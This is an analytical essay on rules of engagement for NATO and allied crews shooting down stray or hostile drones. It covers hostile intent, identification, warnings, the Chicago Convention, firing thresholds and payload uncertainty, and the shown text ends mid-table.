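Two public handbooks for people who draft rules of engagement explain how military lawyers usually frame that reason. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law published the *San Remo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* in 2009, and the US Naval War College published a successor, the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, in 2022. Neither handbook binds NATO or discloses what NATO's own rules contain.

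In this framework, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent is the threat of an imminent one. Either can justify force in self-defence. Countries differ on how imminent an attack must be and on whether a unit may use self-defence to protect people outside it. The second difference matters to the interceptor crew because the drone is flying towards the town, not at them. If their country limits self-defence to the unit itself, they need a separate rule that lets them protect civilians.

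A propeller drone commits its hostile act when it hits something, which is too late for the defenders. They would therefore have to rely on hostile intent, but the usual signs of it are hard to apply to a drone. These include aiming a weapon, taking up an attack profile, closing to weapon-release range, and ignoring warnings. A one-way attack drone is itself the weapon, so it does not aim or release one, and it may not start its final dive until seconds before impact. Ignoring warnings does not establish intent either, because a drone that has lost its way also ignores them.

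Any intent is that of whoever programmed the drone, perhaps hundreds of kilometres away and several hours earlier. Jamming may since have pushed the drone off course. A lost drone can fly the same straight line at the same speed as one aimed at a town.

Evidence of intent can take weeks to arrive. A Russian Kh-101 cruise missile crashed at Tarnawa-Kolonia in eastern Poland at 3:46 on 30 July 2026, after about six minutes in Polish airspace. At around five that morning, a senior member of the defence ministry asked General Ireneusz Nowak, Poland's operational commander, whether Russia had aimed it at Poland. He put the chance at 50–50. By mid-September he was 80 per cent sure that it had, he told Rzeczpospolita (*Gen. Nowak*, 2026). By then he knew that the missile was new, carried a warhead and had guidance highly resistant to jamming. Its route over Ukraine also suggested that it had no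 target there. He was still waiting for an answer from the intelligence services.

Nowak needed wreckage, a reconstructed route and more than six weeks to go from 50 to 80 per cent confidence about what the sender intended. A duty officer with three minutes and a track on a screen cannot do as well. The officer may not have to judge intent, however, because Romanian law and Poland's order of 17 September both depend mainly on whether a drone has crossed the border.

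A lost drone with a live warhead is as dangerous to the people in its path as one aimed at them, which is a good reason to avoid relying on intent when deciding whether a track is a target. Intent matters far more afterwards, when governments decide whether to treat an incursion as an accident or an attack. It also matters before an engagement if the aircraft has a crew, because a pilot who has made a navigational error can be told to turn round.

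### The factors NATO has made public

NATO has not published a threshold for firing, but Rutte named some of the factors on 23 September 2025. He said commanders decide in real time using available intelligence and consider "intent, armament and potential risk to Allied forces, civilians or infrastructure". He did not say how much weight each factor has, or whether one alone can justify firing.

The following month, allies were discussing more specific common criteria, based mainly on an intruder's weapons and flight path. Officials said fighter jets with air-to-ground missiles should count as legitimate targets, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed by Euromaidan Press. Defence ministers were due to discuss the proposal on 15 October 2025, and any version they adopted is not public.

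Both lists are easier to apply to a fighter than to a drone. A pilot flying alongside a Russian jet can see what hangs under its wings, but a Geran-2 carries its warhead inside its body, and an empty decoy can look much the same from outside. Because a drone's intent can't be read and its armament is hidden, the decision depends mostly on its flight path and on who is in danger at the end of it.

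The centre needs time to measure a drone's course. Suppose the town is 4 km wide and the drone is 20 km away. It will pass over the town only if its course is within about six degrees of a line to the middle of the town. If each radar position may be wrong by about 100 metres to either side, then after 20 seconds, when the drone has flown 1 km, the centre can estimate its course only to within about eight degrees. After a minute the drone has flown 3.1 km and the error is down to about three degrees. The centre therefore needs most of a minute to tell whether the drone is heading for the town or past it, and longer if the radar detects it only intermittently.

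Even with a good estimate of a drone's course, operators cannot be sure where the drone will go. On 20 November 2026 Polish forces tracked 11 objects that might have threatened the country's airspace, and only three crossed the border. A drone flying towards a town may be heading for a power station 40 km beyond it, or may have no target. Operators can reasonably treat a course towards people as a sign of danger, but it is not evidence that somebody chose those people as a target.

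### The Estonian sequence

Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, gave the most concrete public account of the steps in July 2026. The control centre identifies the object, for example by radar. The pilot then identifies it by eye. Someone confirms that the shot can avoid or minimise damage on the ground, and the pilot can then fire.

In the first step, radar and flight data narrow a crowded sky to a few tracks that might be drones and show the pilot where to look. In the second, the pilot looks at the object, mainly to catch radar errors. This is the only step in which somebody sees the object itself instead of a symbol for it, so the pilot can spot a cockpit with a person inside.

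Pevkur described the sequence in an interview and did not say how close the pilot must get, whether a thermal camera image counts as a sighting, or what happens if the pilot and the control centre disagree. An actual order would have to cover all three. Two incidents provide some of the answers.

### 19 May 2026

The shoot-down over Estonia on 19 May came before Pevkur's description but fits it fairly well. *Romanian F-16 shoots down drone in Estonia during NATO air policing mission* (Marica, 2026) cites the Romanian defence ministry's account. NATO's air operations centre at Uedem issued an alert, and two F-16s took off from Lithuania at about 11:03. The pilots completed the procedures for identifying the target and for authority to engage, then shot the drone down with an air-to-air missile. Romania's interim defence minister, Radu Miruță, said that an F-16 can shoot down a drone only if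 a series of conditions is met at the same time, and that these conditions had been met.

Neither he nor the ministry listed the conditions. They described the alert, the identification and the authorisation, but did not mention a check on what was below. The pilots may well have made one, probably with the help of daylight, since it was late morning.

The drone was Ukrainian. Reuters reported this as a suspicion on the day, and Rutte confirmed it on 20 May (Marica, 2026, *NATO’s air defences “effective yet again,” says Mark Rutte*). Nothing published shows whether the pilots knew. They identified the object well enough to shoot it down, which may not have required establishing whose it was.

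The seven labels fit this case poorly because they combine whose side an object is on with how dangerous it is. Ukraine had no hostile intent towards Estonia, and Estonia supports Ukraine. If the centre had labelled the drone a friend because of its owner, a crew following the US definitions could not have fired at it even on weapons free, except in self-defence or under a specific order. Yet a stray strike drone over Estonia may carry a live warhead, whoever launched it. It is not publicly known whether the rules allowed the pilots to treat the drone as hostile because of the danger, or whether they had authority to shoot at a drone without that label.

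This case and the MiG-31 incident show that neither an aircraft's nationality nor its country's friendship with NATO determines whether it is shot down. NATO escorted three Russian aircraft out of Estonia and shot down a Ukrainian one. Rules for drones should therefore let a centre mark a track as dangerous without calling its owner an enemy. Otherwise, an officer who learns that a drone is Ukrainian might hesitate for a reason unrelated to the risk to people below.

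### 20 November 2026

The Swedish Gripen pilot over Poland had permission to fire but could not identify his target. Polish forces had declared a yellow alert at 1:40 on 20 November and raised it to red at 5:49. Uedem had issued a "condition based order", a form of pre-authorisation, according to Fakti.bg's *Swedish Gripen pilot had permission to shoot down missile over Poland*.

According to NV, the pilot reported that the object was probably a Kh-101, but he could not confirm this by eye or with the aircraft's electro-optical sensors. Nowak said nobody used weapons that night because "not all the conditions" for using them had been met, according to the Ukrainian outlet TSN.

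Official sources confirm most of this, some parts better than others. Försvarsmakten's *JAS Gripen i luftförsvarsinsats över Polen*, the Swedish Armed Forces' own statement, reports that Swedish pilots followed several targets in Polish airspace under Uedem's command, in very difficult weather and visibility. It does not mention permission to fire or a failed identification. Those details come from Nowak, who spoke on the record to *Rzeczpospolita*, and the other reports repeat his account. He is a senior official who was responsible for Polish airspace that night, but the Gripens were under Uedem's command, not his. His account is credible, but neither NATO nor Sweden has confirmed it.

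It also fits an earlier Swedish statement. In September 2025, Sweden's supreme commander, Michael Claesson, said the pilot might take the final decision in a serious violation of Swedish airspace, according to Vialko in *Sweden responds on whether it will shoot down Russian jets*. He was talking about Russian fighters and the use of force as a last resort.

Pevkur left open whether the pilot had to see the target through the canopy. Nowak's reference to the electro-optical sensors suggests that he did not. If the pilot tried them after failing to see the target with his own eyes, an image on a screen would presumably have been enough.

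It is less clear why the pilot needed a picture at all. Fakti.bg reports that Poland knew where Russia had launched its weapons, how many there were and which way they were flying. Kyiv Independent's *Swedish Gripen pilot unable to shoot down suspected Russian missile over Poland* reports that Poland also had tracking data from Ukraine. All three objects that crossed the border flew faster than 800 km/h, so Nowak inferred that they were either Kh-101s or Geran-5 jet drones. Since 1 October, Polish rules had allowed sensor data to replace a visual check. A pilot under Polish command might therefore have been free to fire on that evidence. But the Gripens were under NATO command, and perhaps under Swedish national limits too, so a stricter condition may have applied.

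A stricter condition was justified because a speed of 800 km/h rules out light aircraft, helicopters and propeller drones, but not fighters. On 30 July a Ukrainian pilot had chased a Kh-101 towards Poland and turned away about 20 seconds before reaching the border, Poland's deputy defence minister said in *Poland confirmed the falling of Kh-101 missile*. At 800 km/h, that is less than 4.5 km from the border. A jet following a missile has much the same speed, course and origin, so the sensor data for the two will largely match. Ukraine's new reports on its own aircraft reduce the danger of mistaking a jet for a missile, if they arrive in time.

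Officials did not quickly agree on what the wreckage was either. The governor of the Podkarpackie region counted one missile and two jet drones, according to European Pravda's *Шведський Gripen отримав дозвіл збити російську ракету над Польщею* (2026), while prosecutors were counting three missiles by 22 November, according to a headline that HuffPost Greece (2026) reproduced. If officials can disagree about wreckage on the ground, a pilot in cloud should not have to identify the exact model. The difference between a Kh-101 and a Geran-5 hardly mattered to the decision to fire, because neither has anyone on board and Russia had launched both towards Ukraine that night. The pilot needed to know that the object was one of these two and not a crewed aircraft such as a MiG.

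Nobody can say whether holding fire led to any harm. HuffPost Greece reports that the fate of the object he was chasing is unknown, and none of the three objects that came down hurt anyone. His decision was right under the order he had been given, and would have been even if a missile had hit a house.

### What takes the place of the pilot's eyes

The interceptor crew in the example has no pilot to send to look at the target. An interceptor drone could not have caught anything flying at 800 km/h, but the crew has the same problem identifying its slower target. The crew can use a camera on the ground or on the interceptor, or a combination of radar, sound and flight data that leaves only one plausible explanation.

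The interceptor's camera may not give a person much time to recognise the drone, though it seems the obvious substitute. Suppose a person needs the drone to be at least 20 pixels wide to recognise it, the drone has a 2.5-metre wingspan, and the camera's image is 640 pixels wide. The time available then depends on the lens and the direction of approach.

| Lens | Range at which the drone is 20 pixels wide | Time to impact, head-on | Time to impact, from behind |
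|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, 20-degree view | 230 m | 2 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Narrow, 5-degree view | 920 m | 8 seconds | 51 seconds |

The interceptor flies at 250 km/h and the drone at 185 km/h, so they close at 435 km/h head-on but at only 65 km/h when the interceptor follows. The two seconds available head-on are too short for a person to look, decide and send a command. A crew that has to rely on the camera would do better with a narrow lens and an approach from behind, although a chase takes distance and the drone may already be too close to the town. A narrow lens has to be pointed accurately, so the radar must already have a good fix on the drone.

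A light aircraft is easier to recognise because its wingspan is about 10 metres. With the wide lens it reaches 20 pixels at 920 metres, four times as far away as the drone. An operator may therefore rule out a crewed aircraft before she can confirm that the target is a drone. She needs the range from the radar to do this, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can look the same size. If the rules require her to make sure that nobody is on board before she works out the type, she can call off the interceptor in time.

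A pilot near the target can also see a second aircraft beside or behind it. A camera with a narrow field of view shows very little besides the object in the middle of the picture, so the operations centre has to watch the surrounding airspace while the operator watches the screen.

In weather like that of 20 November, the camera would probably be useless, since a fighter's more expensive sensors failed, and the crew would have to rely on the track's history. That could be enough if sensors had followed the object continuously from a known launch site, nothing friendly was reported nearby and the strip was closed to other traffic. But it would not be enough if the track first appeared inside the border, because the object might be a light aircraft that had taken off from a field.

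Software can also compare the image with pictures of known drones and give the operator a label and a score. This may help her in the few seconds she has, but if the image is poor, the label is based on that same poor image. The centre should count the label and her agreement with it as one piece of evidence.

### Strict and loose thresholds

A strict threshold lets more drones through, and a loose one leads to more attacks on the wrong targets. The number of wrong attacks depends heavily on what else is flying. In one year, 50 drones and 500 light aircraft and helicopters without working transponders fly low across a hypothetical border region. If its sensors label 98 per cent of each group correctly, they mislabel one drone and ten of the other aircraft.

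The sensors correctly label 49 of the drones, but they also label 10 of the crewed aircraft as drones. If crews fired at everything labelled a drone, about one target in six would have a person on board. No government could accept that, despite the 98 per cent success rate in detecting drones.

If the authorities closed the airspace and the number of such crewed flights fell from 500 to 10, the same sensors would mislabel one crewed aircraft every five years. If crews also needed a clear camera image, and this check rejected 95 per cent of the mislabelled aircraft, the rate would fall to one every hundred years. But poor images would also lead crews to reject, say, a tenth of the real drones, so about five more drones a year would fly on.

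| Rule | Drones that crews may attack, out of 50 | Crewed aircraft that crews may attack by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors only, open airspace | 49 | 10 a year |
| Sensors only, closed airspace | 49 | 1 every 5 years |
| Sensors and camera, closed airspace | 44 | 1 every 100 years |

The last line optimistically assumes that the camera's errors are unrelated to those of the other sensors. On a foggy night the camera confirms nothing, so the defence stops under the strict rule. A yearly average does not show this, and a large raid may come on such a night.

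Whether letting five more drones through is acceptable depends on the harm they do. Romania counted 35 incursions and six shoot-downs by mid-October 2026, and in the published accounts only the drone that hit the flats at Galați injured anyone. Drones that nobody shot down have so far usually done little harm, whereas a missile that hits a crewed light aircraft will almost certainly kill those on board. This difference favours a strict threshold in peacetime.

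Supporters of a looser threshold can reply that this record comes from a period in which most intruders were probably lost or unarmed. Nowak assumes that the next step after the July missile could be an attack on critical infrastructure or an arms factory. If Russia began to aim drones at Polish or Romanian towns, the harm from each drone that got through would rise sharply, and past incidents would be a poor guide. This serious argument supports loosening the threshold when the evidence changes, but it does not show that the threshold is too strict today.

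Setting a separate standard for each question would resolve much of the disagreement. The standard should be strict on whether anyone is on board, because mistaking a crewed aircraft for a drone would kill people. It can be looser on who launched the drone and why, since neither changes the danger to the town. The hypothetical drone could then become a target without proof that it was Russian, as long as its history or a clear image showed that it had no crew.

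The standard can also rise as the interceptor approaches. A crew could launch when the centre labels the track suspect and attack only if the centre then labels it hostile. If the centre labelled the track suspect a minute after the drone crossed the border, it would have most of the interceptor's flight of about two minutes and 20 seconds to decide whether it is hostile. If the track turned out to be an ambulance helicopter and the interceptor turned away in time, the launch would waste a flight. It would still bring a fast, hard-to-see object close to a crewed aircraft, so crews should not launch at every unknown track just because they can call the interceptor back.

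## Engaging an aircraft that cannot be warned

A warning gives the people in an aircraft a chance to avoid force, and their response helps the defenders identify them. An attack drone has nobody on board to answer, so the defenders have to identify it in other ways, and the people who need a chance to avoid force are on the ground below. A crew that is sure it is watching a drone may therefore see no point in radioing a warning. But if the crew has mistaken an ambulance helicopter for a drone, the helicopter's pilot could still answer.

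### How a fighter warns a pilot

The EU's rules of the air set out the signals used when a fighter intercepts a civil aircraft. The fighter flies slightly above and ahead of the aircraft, normally on its left. It rocks its wings and flashes its navigation lights, which means "follow me". The civil pilot rocks her wings in reply and follows. To order a landing, the fighter lowers its landing gear and flies over the runway with its landing lights on. If the civil pilot cannot comply, she switches all her lights on and off at regular intervals. Irregular flashing means that she is in distress.

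The intercepted pilot must also call on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency, and set her transponder to the emergency code. If the two pilots share no language, they use a short list of English phrases, saying each one twice. Air traffic controllers also try to reach her, tell her about the interception and pass on messages. *GM2 SERA.11015 Interception*, from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, adds that interceptor pilots should know that a civil aircraft may have a technical emergency or a hijacker on board.

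A former US Navy fighter pilot, writing in Commercial UAV News, describes how such contact prevented two mistakes off Lebanon in the 1980s. Controllers sent him towards an unidentified aircraft closing on his carrier and authorised him to arm his missiles. He flew close enough to look and found a friendly Learjet that had strayed from its training area. On another night, he heard an American ship announce on the emergency frequency that it was about to fire at an unidentified aircraft, and realised from the position given that the aircraft was his own. His identification equipment was working, but the ship did not recognise him as friendly. He and his crewmate called the ship and turned sharply away, and the ship held fire.

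### Why the steps fail

None of these steps works on the hypothetical drone. It has no crew to hear a radio call or see a fighter rocking its wings. A one-way attack drone following a programmed route will not change course for an escort or obey an order to land. Its operator might be able to redirect it, but the defenders may not know who the operator is, and the operator may have lost contact with the drone or intend the attack.

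An interceptor drone could not give the international warning signals, which depend on a pilot seeing and recognising the intercepting aircraft. It typically has no voice radio either. If the target turned out to be a light aircraft, its pilot might never notice the interceptor, let alone understand that she should turn round.

Mistaking a crewed aircraft for one that cannot be warned can mean that the people on board get no warning. In January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit mistook a Boeing 737 near Tehran for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people.

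### Whom the Chicago Convention protects

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention, covers civil aircraft. Article 3 excludes state aircraft, which include those in military, customs and police service, but still bars them from flying over another country without its permission.

Article 3 bis came four decades later, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had entered prohibited airspace through a navigational error. The following May, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, adopted the article in its *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984). The article requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and not to endanger the people on board during an interception. States may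 order an unauthorised civil aircraft to land, and they must publish their interception rules. Their rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, remain unchanged.

Article 8 requires special permission to fly a pilotless aircraft over another country. It protects that country, not the drone, and does not specify what the country may do if a drone arrives without permission.

Vohs (2025) argues in *Testing NATO's Resolve (Part 2)* that Article 3 bis does not protect a Russian Geran-2, because military drones count as military aircraft of a special type. But a crew may not know whether a drone is military. Kurtpınar and Scott (2024) argue in *The legality of countering potential threats posed by drones* that the article extends to civil drones. In their view, shooting one down is unlawful unless a state is using it for an armed attack, so the police could not lawfully shoot down a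 smuggler's drone.

They accept that the drafters had crewed aircraft in mind and that the words about lives on board do not apply to such drones. This weakens their argument considerably, since the preamble to the 1984 amendment gives the safety of people on board as a reason for the rule. Romania and Germany evidently do not read the article as a complete ban, because their laws let forces destroy some civil drones. But the ban on weapons makes no exception for empty aircraft, so whether it covers civil drones remains an open question.

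### When the law requires a warning

The UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials require officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning before using firearms, with enough time for people to respond. Officers may omit the warning if it would put them at undue risk, expose others to death or serious harm, or be clearly inappropriate or pointless. The principles are not a treaty, but courts often use them to judge whether force was lawful.

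That rule protects the person an officer is about to shoot, so it does not require anyone to warn a drone. Just Security's *Legally Available Options in Response to Russia’s Penetrations of NATO Airspace* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by arguing that drones have no human rights. A state may therefore expel or destroy them as law enforcement, within the limits of its national law. The United States destroyed a Chinese balloon on this basis in 2023. Against a crewed aircraft, human rights law allows potentially lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat.

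In armed conflict, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The warning is for people near the target. This duty does not apply when a country at peace shoots down a stray drone, but an armed conflict can begin quickly. According to Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, an armed conflict would exist if Russia deliberately diverted drones into the Baltic states and they caused the harm it intended there. Unintended damage would probably not be enough.

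A crew cannot determine in six minutes which body of law applies, and it does not need to. A peacetime government also has a duty to protect the lives of people below the line of fire, so it should alert them where it can, whichever law applies.

Lawyers disagree more about states that rely on self-defence. The United States treats every unlawful use of force as an armed attack, which allows force in response, while the International Court of Justice reserves the term for the gravest uses of force. Just Security's 2025 article calls a lone Geran-2 over Romania the hardest case, but suggests that most states would feel entitled to treat it as an attack. The later article finds that the stray Ukrainian drones that damaged sites in Latvia and Estonia did not meet the court's standard.

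Self-defence also requires a state to try all feasible peaceful means first. For an armed crewed aircraft, this usually includes a demand to leave, unless the aircraft is already manoeuvring to attack. Neutrality law likewise lets countries outside a war shoot down a belligerent's aircraft if the violation is serious and the aircraft ignores a demand to leave. It is more sensible to read this rule as requiring a demand only when somebody could receive it, since a literal reading would protect a drone because it cannot receive one.

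Law enforcement is therefore the best legal basis for shooting down the hypothetical drone, provided that national law allows it. On that basis, the state does not have to prove an armed attack or send a demand to an aircraft with no one aboard.

### What can take the place of a warning

Defenders can still look for signs that a person is on board or in control, and can warn people on the ground. The times below are assumptions for a well-prepared operations centre.

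| Substitute | What it can establish | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Published closed airspace | Ordinary traffic should be elsewhere | None on the night |
| Transponder and remote identification | A signal can identify a cooperative aircraft | 10 seconds |
| Call through civil controllers | Whether a flight has clearance and whether a pilot responds | About 70 seconds |
| Contact with Ukraine | Who owns the drone and perhaps what it carries | 1 minute with a direct line, otherwise hours |
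| Jamming | Whether the drone reacts to losing a signal | 30 to 60 seconds |
| Public alert | Nothing about the drone | 1 minute to send, then time to reach shelter |

A published airspace closure reaches only the pilots and drone operators who check the notices, and many do not check or do not follow the rules. Kurtpınar and Scott cite a Eurocontrol study of airspace around Riga, in which 91 per cent of recorded drone flights exceeded the permitted height. The former Navy pilot, who later ran aviation at the US Department of the Interior, recalls families trying out new drones on the National Mall in Washington, unaware that the airspace was closed.

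**Transponders and remote identification.** EU rules require pilots to keep a working transponder on throughout the flight. They exempt aircraft without enough electrical power, except where a transponder is mandatory. A silent pilot can also use a transponder code to signal that her radio has failed. Many civil drones must broadcast a remote identification signal, which includes the position of the operator or the take-off point. Police could use it to find a hobbyist, but only at short range.

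A civil controller can check for a clearance and call the unknown aircraft at the same time. The call should give the aircraft's position and ask for an immediate 90-degree turn. A light aircraft in a standard turn changes direction by three degrees a second, so the turn takes 30 seconds and should then be obvious on radar. If the call takes 40 seconds, the whole test takes 70 seconds. A reply or a prompt turn should stop the attack until somebody has explained the response. Silence is much weaker evidence, because the pilot may be on another frequency or have no working radio.

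The centre could ask Kyiv whether the drone is Ukrainian, what it carries and whether anyone can still control it. Ukraine has good reason to keep its attack routes secret, so it may be more willing to answer questions about one track than to share a flight plan. Without a direct line, the answer will come too late. After stray drones crossed into Latvia on 7 May 2026, Ukraine's foreign minister announced three days later that investigators had traced the cause to Russian electronic warfare.

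A less friendly neighbour can also give notice. On 10 November, Belarus told Lithuania at 22:47 that unidentified objects were heading its way, Lithuania's defence minister said in Daily Baltic's *NATO jets track drone across Lithuania but cannot shoot it down* (2026). He said the drone entered near Druskininkai at about 23:00, which would have given Lithuania about 13 minutes. The centre should use such a message to decide where to search, but should not rely on it to identify a target.

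Jamming the radio link to a hobby drone may make it land or fly home. Jamming satellite navigation may make a military drone crash or switch to another way of navigating. Kurtpınar and Scott call the response unpredictable, so it is doubtful that jamming is a "lesser step" near a town. Some commentators have suggested that one of the May drones lost its signal, relied on onboard software and mistook a Latvian oil terminal for a Russian one. This is speculation, but a jammed drone could make that kind of mistake. Jamming can also disrupt aircraft systems and medical devices. The crew should use it only when the likely result is safer than an interception, and should not have to try it before intercepting.

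During the 11 November alerts, Latvian authorities told residents to stay indoors and keep two walls between themselves and the outside (the "two-wall" rule). They issued the alerts by municipality, according to UNN's *The Baltic states declared an air raid alert over an unidentified drone*. Lithuania's alert covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. Finland restricted air and sea traffic in the eastern Gulf of Finland, partly to protect bystanders, according to Cyprus Mail's *NATO jets scrambled as drone alerts sweep Baltic states* (2026). Residents also needed protection from defensive fire, since debris from a NATO missile later turned up on the ground in Lithuania.

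The timing of the Lithuanian alert is uncertain. Daily Baltic's *Drones trigger two air alerts in Lithuania as Latvia, Estonia warned* (2026) reports that the alert for Alytus County, where Druskininkai lies, began only after another alert ended at about 00:30. If the defence minister's entry time is correct, people under the first part of the drone's route were warned an hour and a half late. But he may have confused the drone with objects that other sensors had followed earlier that night.

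Authorities also have to decide how strongly to warn the public. Before Italian jets shot down a drone on 15 September, Lithuania had issued a yellow alert instead of a red one, because the military saw a need to prepare but no imminent strike. The drone had been in the country for about half an hour. Vilmantas Vitkauskas, head of the National Crisis Management Centre, said that its destruction took seconds and came without warning, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO fighters destroy drone over Kaišiadorys district* (2026). He did not say who had not been warned, but residents who had seen only a yellow alert might not have expected a missile overhead.

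Latvia combined alerts with an interceptor drone on 27 November (News, *Latvia, Estonia issue drone warnings amid reported attacks in Russia*, 2026). This is sensible because the authorities can send an alert while the crew prepares to launch. Sending one for every uncertain track would disturb thousands of people and might teach them to ignore later alerts, so the authorities should alert as small an area as the drone's likely course allows.

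### Does entering a closed zone count as a warning?

A state could treat the airspace closure itself as the warning, on the argument that it has published the boundary and anyone who crosses it has accepted the risk. This would save time and give every crew the same rule. It would also resemble ordinary law, which can punish people for breaking rules they never read.

The argument is strongest for a hobbyist, who could have checked the map before take-off. Her carelessness may justify a fine or the loss of her drone, but not dropping debris on her neighbours, who have broken no rule.

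A rescue team may have good reason to fly a drone in the closed zone and may even have permission. The crew therefore cannot infer from the closure that the team has ignored a warning, because the police may have approved the flight and forgotten to tell the centre. If the centre has the rescue operator's telephone number, it can warn her easily, unlike the sender of an attack drone. Her legal protection is less certain. *The Status and Marking of RPA* (2011), an article on remotely piloted aircraft, notes a disagreement about whether search-and-rescue aircraft are state aircraft, which Article 3 bis does not cover. The crew should spare the drone in either case.

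A drone that has lost navigation may enter the zone even though its operator knew about the zone and programmed a route around it. A notice cannot bring the drone back on course. Forces may still have to destroy it because of the danger it poses, but not because its operator ignored a warning.

The same problem can affect a pilot. The standard interception phrases include "am lost" because a pilot may not know where she is, and then she cannot know she has entered a closed zone. The Korean airliner was also in prohibited airspace by mistake. A closure can give forces a legal power to act and make an unexplained track more suspicious, but it should not count as a warning to anyone on board.

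### What to do before launch

The order for an autonomous interceptor should list the checks that people must finish before launch. The interceptor cannot do these checks itself because it can neither telephone a rescue team nor understand a pilot's reply. The times here start when the drone crosses the border, assuming radar first detects it then.

| Check | Deadline | If it fails or gets no answer |
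|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the closure is in force and the crew has the current list of exempt flights | Before the watch begins | No launch |
| Check for transponder and remote identification signals | 10 seconds | Continue if there is no signal; do not launch at an aircraft that identifies itself as civil |
| Ask civil controllers and rescue services about the track | 30 seconds | No launch until someone has checked |
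| Call on 121.5 MHz and watch for a turn | 70 seconds | Continue after silence; do not launch after a reply or a turn |
| Ask Ukraine, if a direct line exists | 70 seconds | Continue |
| Send the public alert | 60 seconds | Continue, and keep trying to send it |

Staff should start the checks at the same time. If the crew launches after 70 seconds, the interceptor meets the drone 9.4 km from the town, about 2 km closer than if it had launched at once. If that interceptor misses, a second one launched immediately can meet the drone 5.4 km from the town, just beyond the order's 5 km limit. After the alert, people below the first meeting point have almost two and a half minutes to take cover, and people in the town have about five and a half.

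These checks supplement positive identification by giving anyone on board a chance to reveal their presence. The order should therefore let the crew skip the radio call only if sensors have tracked the drone from a known launch site, or if waiting would put people in greater danger. The duty officer should make that decision and record the reason. If radar detects the drone 10 km before the border, the centre can finish every check before the drone crosses and needs no exception.

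In human-supervised mode, the weapon could select an aircraft as a target before anyone had radioed it. The control station should therefore block each launch until a person confirms that the checks for that track are complete. A recorded radio message could go out automatically to save time, but someone still has to listen for the answer.

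## Deciding when the payload is unknown and the wreckage will fall

A crew that is sure nobody is on board a drone may still not know whether it carries explosives. Shooting it down drops wreckage, fuel and possibly a live warhead on whatever is below. Brigadier General Gheorghe Maxim, deputy commander of Romania's Joint Forces Command, described both problems on 29 May 2026, hours after a Russian drone hit a block of flats in the city of Galați. In Agerpres' *Drone incident/Ministry of Defence* (2026), he said the military had not known whether the drone had a warhead or was a decoy, and that debris from a shoot-down can do as much harm as the drone's impact, or more.

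### What sensors can tell about a payload

Radar measures a drone's position, speed and echo strength, none of which depends much on whether it carries a warhead. Speed helps at the extremes, since a track at 500 km/h cannot be a cheap propeller decoy, but one at 185 km/h could be a decoy or an attack drone. Even the speed may be uncertain. Știrile ProTV's *Trei ipoteze luate în calcul de MApN despre drona Rusiei* gives about 100 km/h for the Galați drone, yet the drone covered 10 km in four minutes, which is 150 km/h. Echo strength is a poor guide to size because a small decoy can carry a reflector that makes it look bigger on radar.

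Radio signals reveal even less about the payload. A signal to or from the drone may mean that somebody is steering it or receiving its pictures, but an attack drone can use the same radio as one that only takes photographs. A drone on a programmed route may send no signal.

Observers can identify a drone's airframe from close up. Spain sent two NH-90 helicopters after drones over Romania on 5 November 2026, and the commander of its detachment told Airforce Technology that helicopters are useful against low, slow targets. A helicopter can keep pace with a drone at 185 km/h, so its crew may have minutes to study the wings, the engine and any damage. But the crew cannot see inside the body, and if they fly close enough to look for small differences, an explosion could bring the helicopter down.

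Fighter pilots saw a drone clearly through electro-optical sensors over Lithuania on 11 November, but the next morning Rear Admiral Giedrius Premeneckas, chief of Lithuania's Defence Staff, would not name its type. He pointed out that there was no wreckage to examine, according to tv3.lt's *Vaizdai iš Biržų rajono*.

Usually only the wreckage shows what a drone was carrying. Two days after the Galați strike, the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Press release No. 112* (2026) identified the drone as a Geran-2 whose warhead, equivalent to about 30 kg of TNT, had exploded on impact. In August, a drone crashed into a tree beside a house in Ciușlea, in eastern Romania. *Drone crashes near home in Romania’s Vrancea County* (Popescu, 2026) reports that the authorities evacuated everyone within about 300 metres and that the defence ministry later announced the drone carried no explosives.

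### Armed decoys and friendly warheads

Even if a crew manages to recognise a drone's type, it can't be sure what the drone is carrying. The drone that Italian jets destroyed over Lithuania on 15 September was a Gerbera, President Gitanas Nausėda said in BNS's *Gitanas Nausėda* (2026). That type is usually an unarmed decoy, but this one carried explosives, according to tv3.lt. A friendly country's drone can also be dangerous. The same outlet reports that a Ukrainian drone carrying explosives entered Lithuania from Poland on 18 October and crashed in the Pasvalys district, where its debris damaged a passing car.

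Still, many intruders are harmless. Most of the 17 drones Poland found soon after the September 2025 raid were decoys that did no damage, according to UNN's *Rzeczpospolita*.

A hypothetical example shows how much identifying a drone's type can help. In it, 50 attack drones and 50 decoys cross the border, and 45 of the attack drones and five of the decoys carry a working warhead. Before anyone identifies its type, a given drone has a 50 per cent chance of being armed. An operator with a camera then identifies the type correctly four times out of five. Of the 50 drones she calls attack drones, 37 (74 per cent) are armed. Of the 50 she calls decoys, 13 (26 per cent) are armed. Nine of those 13 are attack drones that she has misidentified.

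Shooting at a decoy over a NATO country at peace wastes a missile and can drop wreckage on the defender's own people. Ignoring anything that looks like a decoy would avoid both harms, but it would give Russia a reason to arm more of them. It is safer for crews to decide mainly by where the drone is and where it is likely to come down, because they can judge these better than what is inside.

### Comparing the harm of firing and of holding fire

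Maxim said pilots base the decision on a "rigorous risk management calculation". The military has not published one, but it would compare the expected harm from holding fire with the expected harm from firing. If the crew holds fire, the expected harm is the chance that the drone comes down among people, multiplied by the casualties it would cause, armed or unarmed. If the crew fires, the expected harm is the total from falling wreckage, a missed shot and hitting the wrong target.

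In this example, the propeller drone is heading for the town, and an interceptor could meet it over fields, the town's edge or the centre. The figures are invented, and "casualties" means people killed or seriously injured.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the drone is armed | 50% |
| Chance that it comes down in the centre if nobody stops it | 40% |
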